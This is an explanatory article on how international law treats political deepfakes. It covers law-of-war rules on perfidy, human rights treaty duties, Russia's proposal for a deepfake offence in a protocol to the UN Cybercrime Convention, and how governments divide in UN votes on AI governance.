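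Suppose an army fakes a video in which the enemy's president orders a retreat, and the enemy's soldiers withdraw and lose a town. This is a lawful ruse, because the video didn't promise the soldiers legal protection. Now suppose the fake president announces an armistice, and the army that made the video shoots the soldiers as they leave their trenches. This is very probably perfidy, and the US Army's 1956 manual on the law of war used a false broadcast of an armistice as an example of treachery. The Lieber Institute article cites another prohibition, on threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. Even when a fake is lawful, commanders must take constant care to spare civilians from the effects of their operations.

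The false Putin address of June 2023 would be a difficult case if a party to the war made it. Its order to evacuate might have badly frightened civilians, but the address did not exploit anyone's trust in legal protection, and its makers may have wanted to cause confusion more than terror.

Existing international law fully covers the use of deepfakes to fabricate a reason for war. The right of self-defence depends on an actual armed attack, so a government cannot make a war lawful by faking one. Nasu compares a deepfaked attack to the Mukden incident of 1931, which the Japanese army staged as a pretext for invading Manchuria.

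### What human rights law requires

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) has more than 170 parties, including Russia and India. It protects people, so Lavrov may benefit from it as an individual, but it does not protect the dignity of the Russian state.

Article 17 prohibits unlawful attacks on a person's honour and reputation and gives everyone a right to legal protection against them. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, has said since 1988 that this protection covers attacks by private people. A state therefore needs some law that victims of damaging deepfakes can use, such as one on defamation or identity theft, but the treaty does not require a special offence. A country can meet the duty with general laws, such as the existing Indian offences that police cited over the Lavrov video.

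Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights limits how far states can restrict deepfakes. It protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, across borders and through any medium. A state may restrict this freedom only by law, and only as far as necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. Falsity alone is not a ground for restriction, so a state must show the harm a deepfake does. It could justify restricting a forged confession released on the eve of an election, but it should not punish an obvious parody of Lavrov. In 2011 the Human Rights Committee added that political leaders are legitimately open to criticism and that prison is never an appropriate penalty for defamation.

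Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is the only article of the treaty that requires states to ban speech. They must prohibit by law any propaganda for war, and any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. A deepfake in which a minister calls for an attack on a neighbouring country could qualify, but one that only insults a government usually would not. The United States has a reservation to this article because its constitution protects speech.

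The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights offers the least certain protection when one state attacks the reputation of someone in another. The Covenant requires a state to ensure the rights of people within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The Human Rights Committee has extended this duty to some conduct abroad, but several governments dispute how far it goes, and a minister in his own country is not under the control of a foreign officer who fakes his voice.

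### One fake with two possible makers

Suppose a deepfake shows the foreign minister of country A calling the people of country B beggars. A and B are partners and at peace. The clip spreads on social media in B for a day, until A's embassy denies that it is real. In one version of this case, a private citizen of B made the clip on a laptop to embarrass B's government. In the other, the intelligence service of country C made it to start a quarrel between A and B.

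| Rule | Private citizen of B | Intelligence service of C |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | No state's act | C's act under Article 4 |
| Non-intervention | Does not apply | Applies, but coercion is probably missing |
| Sovereignty | Does not apply | Arguable, if sovereignty is a separate rule |
| Due diligence | Doubtful, as A may have lost no right | Could bind a fourth country that knowingly hosts C's operators |
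| 1936 convention | Only if a broadcaster in a member state airs the clip | The same |
| 1953 convention | Only if a news organisation reports it as genuine | The same |
| Ministers' immunity and dignity | No breach | Probably no breach |
| Perfidy | No armed conflict | No armed conflict |
| Covenant, Article 17 | B must offer the minister legal protection | C's duty towards a person abroad is disputed |

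In the first version, the outcome depends almost entirely on B's national law. The minister can ask B's police or courts for help, and B must balance his reputation against free speech. A has no obvious claim against B unless B refuses him any remedy.

In the second version, A's lawyers could not be sure of winning even if C confessed, because proving who made the fake does not prove that making it was illegal. C has deceived both countries but has not clearly coerced either, since the minister can deny the clip, A can keep its policy, and B can telephone A before reacting.

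Small changes to the facts would strengthen A's or B's case. If C's officers broke into the computers of A's foreign ministry to post the clip on its official website, A would have a much better sovereignty claim, based on the intrusion and the disruption of its diplomacy. If C kept up a campaign of forged videos and documents until B's government fell, B could rely on Austria's reasoning. C could also make the fake minister threaten to cut off B's gas unless B leaves an alliance. A threat is the most traditional form of coercion, and a forged one puts the same pressure on B as a genuine one, at least until B discovers the forgery. A single deepfake of that kind might breach non-intervention, though no court has decided the point.

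### How large is the gap?

A government that thinks existing law is enough can argue that general rules already cover the deepfakes most likely to cause a disaster. A state may not use one to overthrow a foreign government by force, to betray soldiers who trust an armistice or to justify an invasion. States must also have national laws against war propaganda and attacks on reputation. On this view, states mainly lack evidence of who made a fake and the will to act on it, and another treaty would not necessarily supply either. Governments also left some gaps in the law on purpose. They kept the threshold for intervention high while running their own influence operations, and several left the 1936 convention rather than police their broadcasters under it.

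Nasu takes the opposite view and describes "a swath of unregulated space". Whether a deepfake breaks international law determines how the victim may respond. If C has broken the law, A can demand that it stop and make amends, most likely with an acknowledgement or an apology. A may also take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts, such as suspending a treaty obligation to C, that are allowed as a proportionate response to a breach. If C's act was unfriendly but lawful, A may respond only in ways that were already legal, such as expelling C's diplomats. When the rule is uncertain, A risks breaking the law itself by taking countermeasures against an act that turns out to be lawful.

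Nasu is right about the deepfakes Chernukhin complained of, if a foreign government is making them. Peacetime impersonation of a minister, without a threat, a hack or a sustained campaign, probably breaks no settled rule that binds all states. This gap is much smaller than the one Chernukhin suggested. States could close most of it by agreeing not to impersonate one another's officials with intent to deceive. Such a rule would not need to restrict private speech or mention AI, but it would bind the Russian government too. Private forgers are a different problem, mainly a matter for national criminal law and police cooperation, which the UN Convention against Cybercrime addresses.

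## What new treaty rule is Russia proposing?

Russia wants states to make malicious deepfakes a crime through a protocol to the UN Convention against Cybercrime. The convention lists computer crimes that its members must punish, and it lets their police and courts help one another with evidence. It has not taken effect yet. It needs at least 60 members before they can adopt a protocol, and it had three by mid-November 2026.

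### The proposal of 4 December

RIA Novosti reported that Ilyichev, who runs the ministry's department for new challenges and threats, wants the January talks to focus on criminal liability for "malicious use of artificial intelligence, including the creation of deepfakes", and for spreading terrorist and extremist content online.

Ilyichev argued that the convention had laid a foundation but that criminal technology develops faster than states can ratify treaties, so the priority should now be a protocol with new offences. He is right that ratification is slow, but a protocol doesn't solve that problem because each state has to ratify it too. A better argument for starting now is that treaty talks take years, and a text could be ready by the time the convention has enough members. Amending the convention would take even longer, since members can't propose amendments until five years after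 it takes effect.

Much of the rest of his speech was about money. He wanted to stop criminals from moving funds through online games and crypto mixers, services that pool many users' coins to hide where they came from. He also asked the commission to have the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) write guidance on standardising requests to foreign platforms for electronic evidence. This guidance might do more against deepfakes than a new offence would, because investigators usually need a platform's records to find out who first posted a clip.

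Deepfakes seem to be a late addition to the Russian proposal. Russia had presented a draft protocol to the same commission in June. In August its UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said the draft focused on terrorism and extremism, arms and drugs, the criminal use of AI, unauthorised access to personal data, and drawing minors into crime or people into suicide, РИА Новости reported. On 16 November another ministry official, Grigory Lukyantsev, added human trafficking, the organisation of mass riots, the "rehabilitation of Nazism" and the justification of genocide. Deepfakes are on neither list. Lukyantsev did warn that people can manipulate search engines and chatbots to promote convenient interpretations of events, according to РИА Новости, but that doesn't require deepfakes.

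### What would the offence say?

Published accounts of the draft list headings for its offences but don't give the wording of any clause on deepfakes. Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*, a summary of the governments' written submissions, refers only to "crimes involving AI". Lukyantsev's phrase, the use of AI technologies for unlawful purposes, is circular as a definition. If the purpose is already a crime, the new offence adds only a second charge or a longer sentence for using AI. A judge could not tell from the phrase what would make any other purpose unlawful.

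Ilyichev's version is more specific but also has problems. Taken literally, "creation" covers a person who makes a deepfake and never shows it to anyone, but not a person who spreads someone else's. The rule would therefore not cover Prashant Bhushan, whom Delhi Police suspect only of sharing the deepfake of Lavrov. It would also rely on the word "malicious" to distinguish forgers from satirists, but Ilyichev did not explain what the word means.

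In July, Sergei Plokhov of the Russian Prosecutor General's Office proposed that the protocol define "artificial intelligence", "artificial intelligence technologies" and "critical information infrastructure", among other terms, РИА Новости reported. But a court could not determine from a definition of AI which deepfakes are criminal. For that, the clause would have to specify the intent and the harm, as the convention's existing offences do.

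### Where the convention came from

Russia helped prepare an earlier treaty on computer crime, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, but never signed it. More than 80 countries have joined, including the United States, Brazil and Nigeria. Russia wrote an alternative, according to *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, an explainer by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza. Russia showed a draft to foreign security chiefs in St Petersburg in 2016 and presented a text at the UN the following year.

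In December 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to negotiate a treaty. Russia initiated the resolution and 46 states co-sponsored it, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on the approval of a draft international convention* (2024). The vote was 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions. European Union members, the United States, Britain and Japan were among those that voted against it, but they joined the negotiations and considerably shortened Russia's list of crimes. The treaty's name is also a compromise. Russia had avoided the word "cybercrime", which suggests little beyond hacking, and Meduza reports that Russia plans to object formally to the title when it ratifies the treaty.

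The committee approved the text in August 2024, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 24 December. It gained 72 signatories at a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, which is why diplomats often call it the Hanoi Convention. By 16 November 2026 it had 96, including the European Union.

Signing the treaty does not oblige a state to apply it, and only three states have ratified it. According to the UN's status list, *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*, Qatar ratified on 4 February 2026, Azerbaijan on 15 April and Vietnam on 17 April. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, so it needs 37 more.

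Russia signed the convention in Hanoi but, on the figures from mid-November, was not among the three countries that had ratified it, so it was part of the delay that Ilyichev complained about. In April, Konstantin Kosachev, deputy speaker of the upper house of parliament, told TASS that he expected Russia to complete ratification by the end of the year. India and the United States were not on the UN's list of signatories in July.

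The cybercrime convention would take effect in roughly the middle of 2028 if it moved at the same pace as the UN's convention against organised crime. That treaty also needed 40 ratifications, and it took effect in September 2003, two years and nine months after it opened for signature. The cybercrime convention may take longer because, unlike the earlier treaty, it has an established rival, the Budapest Convention.

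### Which deepfakes does the convention already cover?

None of the convention's offences mentions AI, but most can still cover crimes committed with it because they are defined by what the offender intends and causes rather than by the tool. The final text, available in the European Commission's *Annex 3 to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), requires each member to make the listed conduct a crime in its own law.

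Article 13 of the convention almost perfectly covers a criminal who clones the voice of a company's finance director and uses it to persuade an accountant by phone to transfer money. It applies to anyone who, for gain, dishonestly causes another person to lose property by a "deception as to factual circumstances" made through a computer system, if the deception leads the victim to do something he would not otherwise do. The convention defines a computer system broadly enough to include a phone. A new offence for voice cloning would add little in such cases.

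Article 13 requires an actual loss of property, and members may choose whether to punish attempts. It probably doesn't cover the impostor who imitated Marco Rubio in 2025, since he apparently failed and there is no sign that he was after money. The article could still cover a political deepfake if its maker wanted to profit from it. For example, someone who bet on the oil price and then released a fake clip of Lavrov cutting off supplies to India would be committing a fairly ordinary fraud.

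Article 16 requires members to punish people who share an intimate image of an adult without that person's consent. But it defines such an image as a "visual recording" of a person that was "private at the time of the recording". When someone uses AI to undress a woman in a holiday photograph, no private moment was recorded. The same is true of most face-swapped pornography, because the original performers made their film for publication.

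Article 16 is better read as leaving out most sexual deepfakes of adults. A prosecutor could point out that the recording may be "made by any means", but that phrase covers the technique and doesn't remove the requirement of privacy at the time of the recording. Members may still ban these deepfakes at home, and the article says they may take other measures on related matters, but the convention does not oblige them to.

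Article 14, on child sexual abuse material, is much wider because it covers material that "depicts, describes or represents" a person under 18 in real or simulated sexual activity. It therefore applies to AI-made images of real children, and also to images of children who do not exist, unless a member uses its option to limit the offence to existing people. Two countries could therefore both apply the convention correctly and still disagree about whether it covers a wholly synthetic image.

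Through a reservation, Qatar has opted out of Articles 14 and 16, as well as Article 15 on grooming, which it says are incompatible with Islamic law and with Qatari legislation and social values. Only two of the convention's three current members have therefore accepted the articles that deal with the most common criminal deepfakes.

Sexual images do seem to be the most common kind of deepfake. Half of the member states that replied to a Council of Europe survey had investigations or court cases involving crimes committed with AI or made easier by it. Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material made up almost 80 percent of the reported offences. These figures depend on what police notice and what national laws already forbid, so they may understate political fakes. Still, they are a good reason to fix Article 16 through a protocol. Negotiators could extend its definition to cover realistic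 images of a real person who did not consent. Neither Nebenzya's list nor Lukyantsev's includes that offence.

The offence closest to faking a political speech is computer-related forgery, in Article 12. It covers anyone who intentionally and without right enters or alters data to make it inauthentic, intending others to treat it as authentic "for legal purposes". A forged contract, identity document or court exhibit meets this test. The fake of Lavrov telling India to mind its own business does not, because it was meant to anger viewers rather than prompt them to take a legal step. The Indian forgery offence that Delhi Police cited is broader, since intent to harm someone's reputation is enough.

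The fake Putin address of June 2023 is a harder case, because its makers wanted listeners to treat a recorded evacuation order as official. A prosecutor could argue that this was a legal purpose, though the defence would reply that people who flee their homes are acting out of fear, not for a legal purpose. The prosecutor would not need to win that argument, because the reported break-in at the broadcasters would fall under Article 7, which covers illegal access to a computer system regardless of what the intruder does once inside.

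None of these articles covers a fake that someone posts from their own account, for no money and without hacking anything. Most of the deepfakes the ministry complains about are probably of this kind.

### Help with evidence

The convention can help the police even when a deepfake is not an offence under it. Members must cooperate over electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Meduza reads this as covering an act that both countries treat as serious. If two members each punish malicious deepfakes that heavily, their police could exchange account records without any protocol.

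The four-year threshold would exclude the Indian case even if India joined the treaty, because the offences Delhi Police cited carry maximum sentences of three years or less. A government that wants foreign help with deepfakes can therefore raise its own penalties, but that is a bad reason to lengthen sentences.

Unlike this route, a protocol would oblige the states that joined to make the conduct a crime, so a forger could not settle in one of them where it was legal. It could also bring in the convention's rules on freezing and confiscating the proceeds of crime, which apply only to the convention's own offences. Confiscation, though important against drug trafficking, would be of little use against a clip that embarrasses a minister.

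### The offences that Russia lost

Russia submitted its own full draft convention in 2021. It listed 23 crimes, compared with nine in the Budapest Convention, according to Digital Watch's *Russia submits a draft new cybercrime convention*. Meduza identifies eleven crimes that negotiators left out of the final text, and most of them reappear in the lists that Nebenzya and Lukyantsev gave in 2026.

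| Offence in Russia's 2021 draft, absent from the convention | In the 2026 lists? |
|---|---|
| Terrorist activity | Yes |
| Extremist activity | Yes |
| Drug trafficking | Yes |
| Arms trafficking | Yes |
| Drawing minors into dangerous unlawful acts | Yes |
| Incitement to suicide | Yes |
| Rehabilitation of Nazism, justification of genocide | Yes |
| Digital information made to mislead users | No, though "criminal use of AI" may overlap |
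| Incitement to subversive or armed activity | No, though "mass riots" may overlap |
| Counterfeit medicines | No |
| Copyright violations | No |

The closest precedent for a deepfake ban is the offence of creating digital information to mislead users. In the 2021 draft, it covered data that a user could mistake for data he already knew and trusted, if it caused substantial harm. A fake bank website fits that definition well. A deepfake of a minister whose face and voice the audience knows would also fit, if a court accepted a diplomatic quarrel as substantial harm. The 2021 text is better than Ilyichev's formula in one respect, because it requires harm and doesn't depend on the technology used. But it is also very broad, and the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 criticised the draft as a whole for "blunt and vague provisions".

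Russia was demanding a protocol before it took an interest in deepfakes. In August 2024, in the last round of negotiations, the Russian Federation (2024) complained that the text left out terrorism, extremism, drugs, weapons and crimes involving minors. It said that the only alternative to a broad list in the convention was an additional protocol, and that the General Assembly should order one. It added that Western delegations had suggested a protocol earlier, when they wanted these offences out of the main text. The statement did not mention AI.

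Those delegations did accept one compromise, Article 4. If another UN treaty already requires a member to punish a crime such as drug trafficking, the member must also punish that crime when people commit it online. Article 4 doesn't cover deepfakes, because no other UN treaty makes them a crime.

The January talks were going to happen regardless of deepfakes, and most of Russia's demands were already on its list five years ago. Ilyichev may be sincere about the danger. But a deepfake offence is also the most attractive item on a list that other governments have already rejected once, and he proposed it together with "extremist content", one of the least attractive. Kenneth Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, calls the January meeting another opening for Russia's "information control agenda". Governments that want only the deepfake offence can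 ask to negotiate it separately.

### How a protocol would become law

When the General Assembly adopted the convention in resolution 79/243, it also told the negotiating committee to continue its work. The committee's text for that resolution, the United Nations' *Draft resolution for consideration by the General Assembly* (2024), provides for a draft protocol "addressing, inter alia, additional criminal offences as appropriate". The words "as appropriate" leave room for a protocol with few new offences, or perhaps none. An earlier version would have started the talks within a year of the convention's adoption, but the negotiators changed this to two years.

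A deepfake offence would have to get through four stages before it bound anyone:

1. The committee, which is open to all UN members, negotiates a draft in two sessions of ten working days. The first runs from 18 to 29 January 2027 in Vienna, according to UNODC's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*, and the second will follow in New York in 2028.
2. The convention takes effect and gains at least 60 members. Until then, their joint assembly, the Conference of the States Parties, may not consider a protocol for adoption.
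3. The Conference adopts the protocol, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.
4. States ratify the protocol, which then takes effect on whatever terms it sets for itself.

The committee has the same voting rule as the Conference. It must try for consensus first, and if that fails, it can decide by two-thirds of the representatives present and voting, as Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* explains. The 79 states that backed Russia in 2019 would have fallen short, with about 57 percent of the votes cast for or against. Russia's side also lost during the negotiations, when more than 100 states voted against Iran's attempt to delete human rights safeguards.

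Russia may have better odds in the Conference, because only members of the convention can vote there. If Western governments sign but delay ratification, they will have no vote on the protocol. They would not be bound by the result, but they would lose the chance to narrow it, as they narrowed the convention itself. None of the states that led the opposition are among the first three members.

In January 2026 the committee failed to agree on the Conference's rules of procedure, mainly because Russia and the African Group wanted tighter limits on civil society groups and companies than the European Union and its allies did. Ian Tennant, writing for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation, expected talks on a protocol to wait until the rules were final. UNODC nevertheless lists the January 2027 meeting as the first session to negotiate a draft. Anjum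 and Abdalla (2026) reported in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that the rules were still unresolved in late November. The committee can probably start drafting without them, since they govern a different body, but the dispute could easily use up part of the ten days.

Some delegations will also dispute the agenda. The United States said in its submission that the talks were premature because the convention is untested, and that the committee should first decide whether it needs a protocol. Brazil, Nigeria and Ecuador want to go ahead with a more limited text. Brazil warned against including offences on which there is too little international agreement, which would seem to rule out extremism, whereas sexual deepfakes would be much easier to agree on.

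### Who would be bound?

Only members of the convention can join a protocol, and a member that stays out has no duties under it. When the committee approved the convention, its chair stressed that it prohibits conduct by individuals rather than regulating states, according to CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime*. A protocol on the same model would require governments to prosecute forgers, but it would not by itself forbid a government to make deepfakes of another government's ministers, which is the main gap in existing law. An intelligence officer who made such a clip could in theory face charges abroad, but his own government would be unlikely to hand him over or supply the evidence.

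The protocol could help Russia pursue private forgers abroad. The convention allows a member to claim jurisdiction over crimes against its citizens or against the state itself, wherever they happen. If the protocol used the same rule, Russia could open a case against somebody in Delhi or Berlin for a deepfake of Lavrov and ask the local police for the suspect's account records. The police could refuse if they had substantial grounds for believing that Russia wanted to punish the suspect for his political opinions.

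## How do governments divide over international rules for AI?

On 24 November 2026, the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, where all member states discuss economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The vote in New York came ten days before Ilyichev proposed a deepfake offence in Vienna.

Russia also won 79 votes in 2019, when it started the talks on the cybercrime convention. A contested protocol needs a two-thirds majority, so 79 votes would again fall short. Against the same 57 opponents, Russia would have needed 114 votes, including 35 from the 42 countries that abstained.

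### What is in the Russian draft?

Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the 13-point draft, Коммерсантъ reported. It mainly concerns two bodies that the General Assembly set up by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The other, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum for discussing policy.

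Russia wanted governments to review the first year of both bodies and confirm their support, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. Russia's draft resolution affirms the UN's central role in coordinating the global discussion of AI. It calls for technology transfer to poorer countries, the preservation of cultural and linguistic diversity, and stronger "digital sovereignty", meaning a state's control over the data, networks and software it depends on.

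Russia left military AI out of the draft but included a clause saying that human rights "must be respected, protected and promoted" throughout the life cycle of AI systems. Russia conceded little by including it, because the clause repeats almost word for word language from a US-led resolution that the General Assembly adopted without a vote in 2024. The clause doesn't settle how a government should weigh free speech against a politician's reputation, which is the difficult question for any law on deepfakes.

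Accounts of the draft in the Russian press and EconoTimes, a financial news site, mention neither deepfakes nor false content. So the 79 votes show support for a larger UN role in civilian AI and for help to developing countries, but they are poor evidence of support for a deepfake offence. The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December, with no sign of a vote by 5 December. The Assembly usually confirms what its committees approve, but the resolution would not be binding.

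### Why did 57 countries vote against it?

Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, presented the vote as a challenge to Western control. In Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), he said the draft's supporters want to build a digital future "without being dictated to by a handful of states and corporations". He accused Western countries of using pretexts to delay decisions, particularly on sharing technology and development aid.

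The opponents objected mostly on procedural grounds, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on a UN press release. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the text broke an earlier commitment and was meant to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions had begun. That process was probably the review, due in 2027, of the Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding commitments from 2024. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Britain said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies.

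(EconoTimes gives 47 abstentions where the Russian reports give 42. It gives the same figure, 47, for a trade resolution that the committee approved at the same time, so this is probably a slip. It also dates the vote to 25 November, but Sputnik's report went up shortly before midnight on the 24th, New York time.)

Chumakov's explanation doesn't fit the Europeans well. They joined the consensus on the panel and the dialogue in 2025. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build up AI, with US support, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. In November 2025 the Second Committee itself passed a text on information technology for development by 174 votes to 2, with Argentina and the United States opposed, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025).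 Most of the 57 were therefore willing to support development texts, though not Russia's. Russian authorship may have lost the text votes because of the war in Ukraine, but none of the delegations that EconoTimes cites gave that as a reason.

The countries Russia said it was helping were also divided. Zambia abstained because poorer states had no secured funding to take part in the second Global Dialogue. Mexico voted in favour but called on members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies.

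The American complaint probably refers to open-source AI, which anyone can download, alter and run. Chumakov acknowledged that some governments thought early versions of the draft paid too much attention to open-source AI, and said Russia had removed the most problematic passages. Open models help countries that can't afford American services or can't get access to them. They also let a forger make deepfakes on a private computer, with no company to refuse the request or keep a record of it. Russia can reasonably want both open access and punishment for forgers, but open access makes forgers harder to punish.

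### How has Russia voted on other AI texts?

Russia supported the scientific panel again in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved its 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Ukraine abstained because one member, Andrei Neznamov, is Russian.

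Russia has called for international law to protect against deepfakes, but it opposed three texts on military AI that were put to a vote in late 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

| Text | For | Against | Abstaining | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI (2025) | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | Against |
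| AI in nuclear command (2025) | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Against |
| Autonomous weapons (2025) | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against |
| Members of the scientific panel (2026) | 117 | 2 | 2 | For | Against |
| Russian draft, committee vote (2026) | 79 | 57 | 42 | For | Against |

The first of these resolutions only arranged informal talks in Geneva about the military use of AI. Russia, the United States, Burundi, Israel and North Korea opposed it. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) notes that the United States had backed a similar text in 2024. Russia had opposed that one too.

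In the nuclear resolution, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. Britain and France also voted against it. Britain, France and the United States had declared in 2022 that humans would stay in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, so a vote against the resolution did not necessarily mean support for letting machines make them.

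Russia's position on deepfakes conflicts most directly with its position on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. It has told the UN that existing international law is sufficient for these weapons and no new treaty is needed. It also wants to keep the discussion in a group of government experts in Geneva, which works by consensus, so Russia can block any result. It objects to parallel talks elsewhere, much as the European Union objected to the Russian draft in November.

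Russia has supported UN texts on civilian AI and opposed those that examine how armed forces use it. This pattern suggests that Russia would accept international rules for companies and private forgers much more readily than rules for its own security services, although five votes on non-binding texts are a small sample and some of Russia's objections concern the forum as much as the substance. Russia is not alone in this reluctance, since the United States voted with it on all three military texts.

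If negotiators copied the military exclusion from Russia's draft into a rule on deepfakes, the rule might not cover a fake made by a military intelligence service, even though it would cover an identical clip made by a student.

### Binding rules under the UN

Russia favoured new treaties on information technology long before the present interest in AI. It published a draft convention on international information security in 2011. In 2023 it submitted an updated outline to the UN with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria. Three of those four countries also co-sponsored the AI draft. Under the outline, states would promise not to use information technology to interfere in each other's internal affairs. Such a treaty would bind governments, unlike the proposed protocol to the cybercrime convention, and could cover a foreign intelligence service that made a deepfake of a minister.

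Western governments distrust this idea because of what Russia means by information security. A 2009 agreement among members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that includes Russia and China, treats the spread of information harmful to another state's political system or "spiritual, moral and cultural environment" as a threat. That description could cover an accurate report on corruption as well as a deepfake of Lavrov.

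Many developing countries want the UN to lead for a different reason: they have little influence elsewhere. In August 2025 Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. It stressed sovereignty, fairness and the full inclusion of developing countries in AI governance, the United Nations reported. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations in the Assembly's general debate raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More delegations raised AI than climate change or human rights. But a government that raises AI in a speech does not necessarily want a treaty, and one that wants cheaper computing power may have no interest in making it a crime to create deepfakes.

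### Existing law and voluntary norms

European governments, Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia have generally argued that international law already covers what states do online, and that states should first agree on how it applies. They also support voluntary norms, which are promises about good behaviour that no court can enforce. UN experts agreed on eleven of these in 2015. One is that states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure. None deals with impersonating a government or spreading false content.

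In 2021 a later group of experts, which included a Russian, reported a "worrying increase" in states' covert information campaigns against one another but did not add a norm against them. Governments now continue these discussions in a permanent UN forum called the Global Mechanism. Sixty-one member states gave their views at its opening session in March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *2nd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026).

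States could use that forum to adopt a norm against impersonating each other's officials. The norm would need no ratification and could apply to all state bodies, including military ones. But a government that breaks a voluntary norm has not necessarily broken the law, so the victim may have no right to take countermeasures, which is a good argument for a binding rule.

### The Council of Europe's treaties

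The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, already has a treaty on AI. Governments adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. It takes effect after five ratifications, including three by members of the organisation. Its signatories include the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan.

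Two of the treaty's articles are relevant to deepfakes. Article 5 requires members to take measures that seek to stop people from using AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes. These measures should protect people's ability to form opinions freely. Article 8 requires adequate transparency, including about which content AI has generated. The treaty creates no criminal offence and lets members choose how to meet these requirements, so one country could require labels on synthetic video while another relied on its election law.

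The treaty applies to public authorities, so it is more useful than a criminal protocol when a ministry publishes a fake. However, members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it doesn't cover national defence. An intelligence service that made a deepfake of a foreign minister would probably rely on one of these exceptions. The Council of Europe, like Russia, has thus largely avoided regulating the most sensitive state uses of AI.

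Russia had no part in negotiating the Council of Europe's AI treaty because the Council expelled it in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia could join the treaty only by invitation, and every existing party would have to agree.

The Budapest Convention, an older Council of Europe treaty, is a useful precedent for the Russian protocol. Governments negotiating the convention could not agree on whether to punish racist speech, which American law largely protects, so in 2003 they put the offence in an optional protocol. The United States joined the convention but not the protocol, which has far fewer members than the convention. An offence of making deepfakes might also be accepted only by countries that already wanted it, even if police cooperation is widely accepted.

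The Council of Europe has mainly produced guidance on disinformation. In 2023, a committee of government representatives adopted a note that recommends independent fact-checking and changes to the design of platforms. Its secretary general, Alain Berset, has raised the idea of a treaty on disinformation and foreign interference. Negotiators would have to define disinformation in a way the European Court of Human Rights could accept, and such a definition would exclude most of what Chernukhin calls "fakes".

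### American resistance to central control

The United States under President Trump objects to any UN authority over AI. When the Assembly approved the scientific panel, the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, said that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", the Associated Press reported. She added that authoritarian governments might influence international bodies and use them to promote "controlled surveillance societies". On military AI, the American delegation warned of "centralized control over a critical technology", according to Klare.

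The fear of authoritarian influence has some basis, given what Russia has tried to put into the cybercrime convention. But that fear is a much weaker reason to oppose the panel, which only assesses evidence and includes two Americans. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel.

American policy was very different in March 2024, when the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. The resolution described AI governance as "an evolving area" and called on countries to protect personal data and human rights, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. It also encouraged watermarks, labels and other ways for people to tell AI-generated content from authentic recordings. It passed without a vote because no state, including Russia, asked for one. So UN members have already agreed, in a non-binding text,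 on a measure against deepfakes that punishes nobody for speech. A government wanting quick progress could start from that wording. The present American government would probably leave deepfakes to national law and to cooperation with countries it chooses.

### China and India

China and India both voted for the Russian draft, TASS reported, along with Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Qatar. Neither shares Russia's whole position.

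China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. In 2024 its ambassador, Fu Cong, called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum", according to Oneindia. China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025. Vesti reported an agreement on creating it on 18 November 2026. China is more flexible than Russia on weapons. Fu said in 2024 that China could support an Assembly resolution on military AI, and in 2025 China abstained in a vote on autonomous weapons while Russia voted against.

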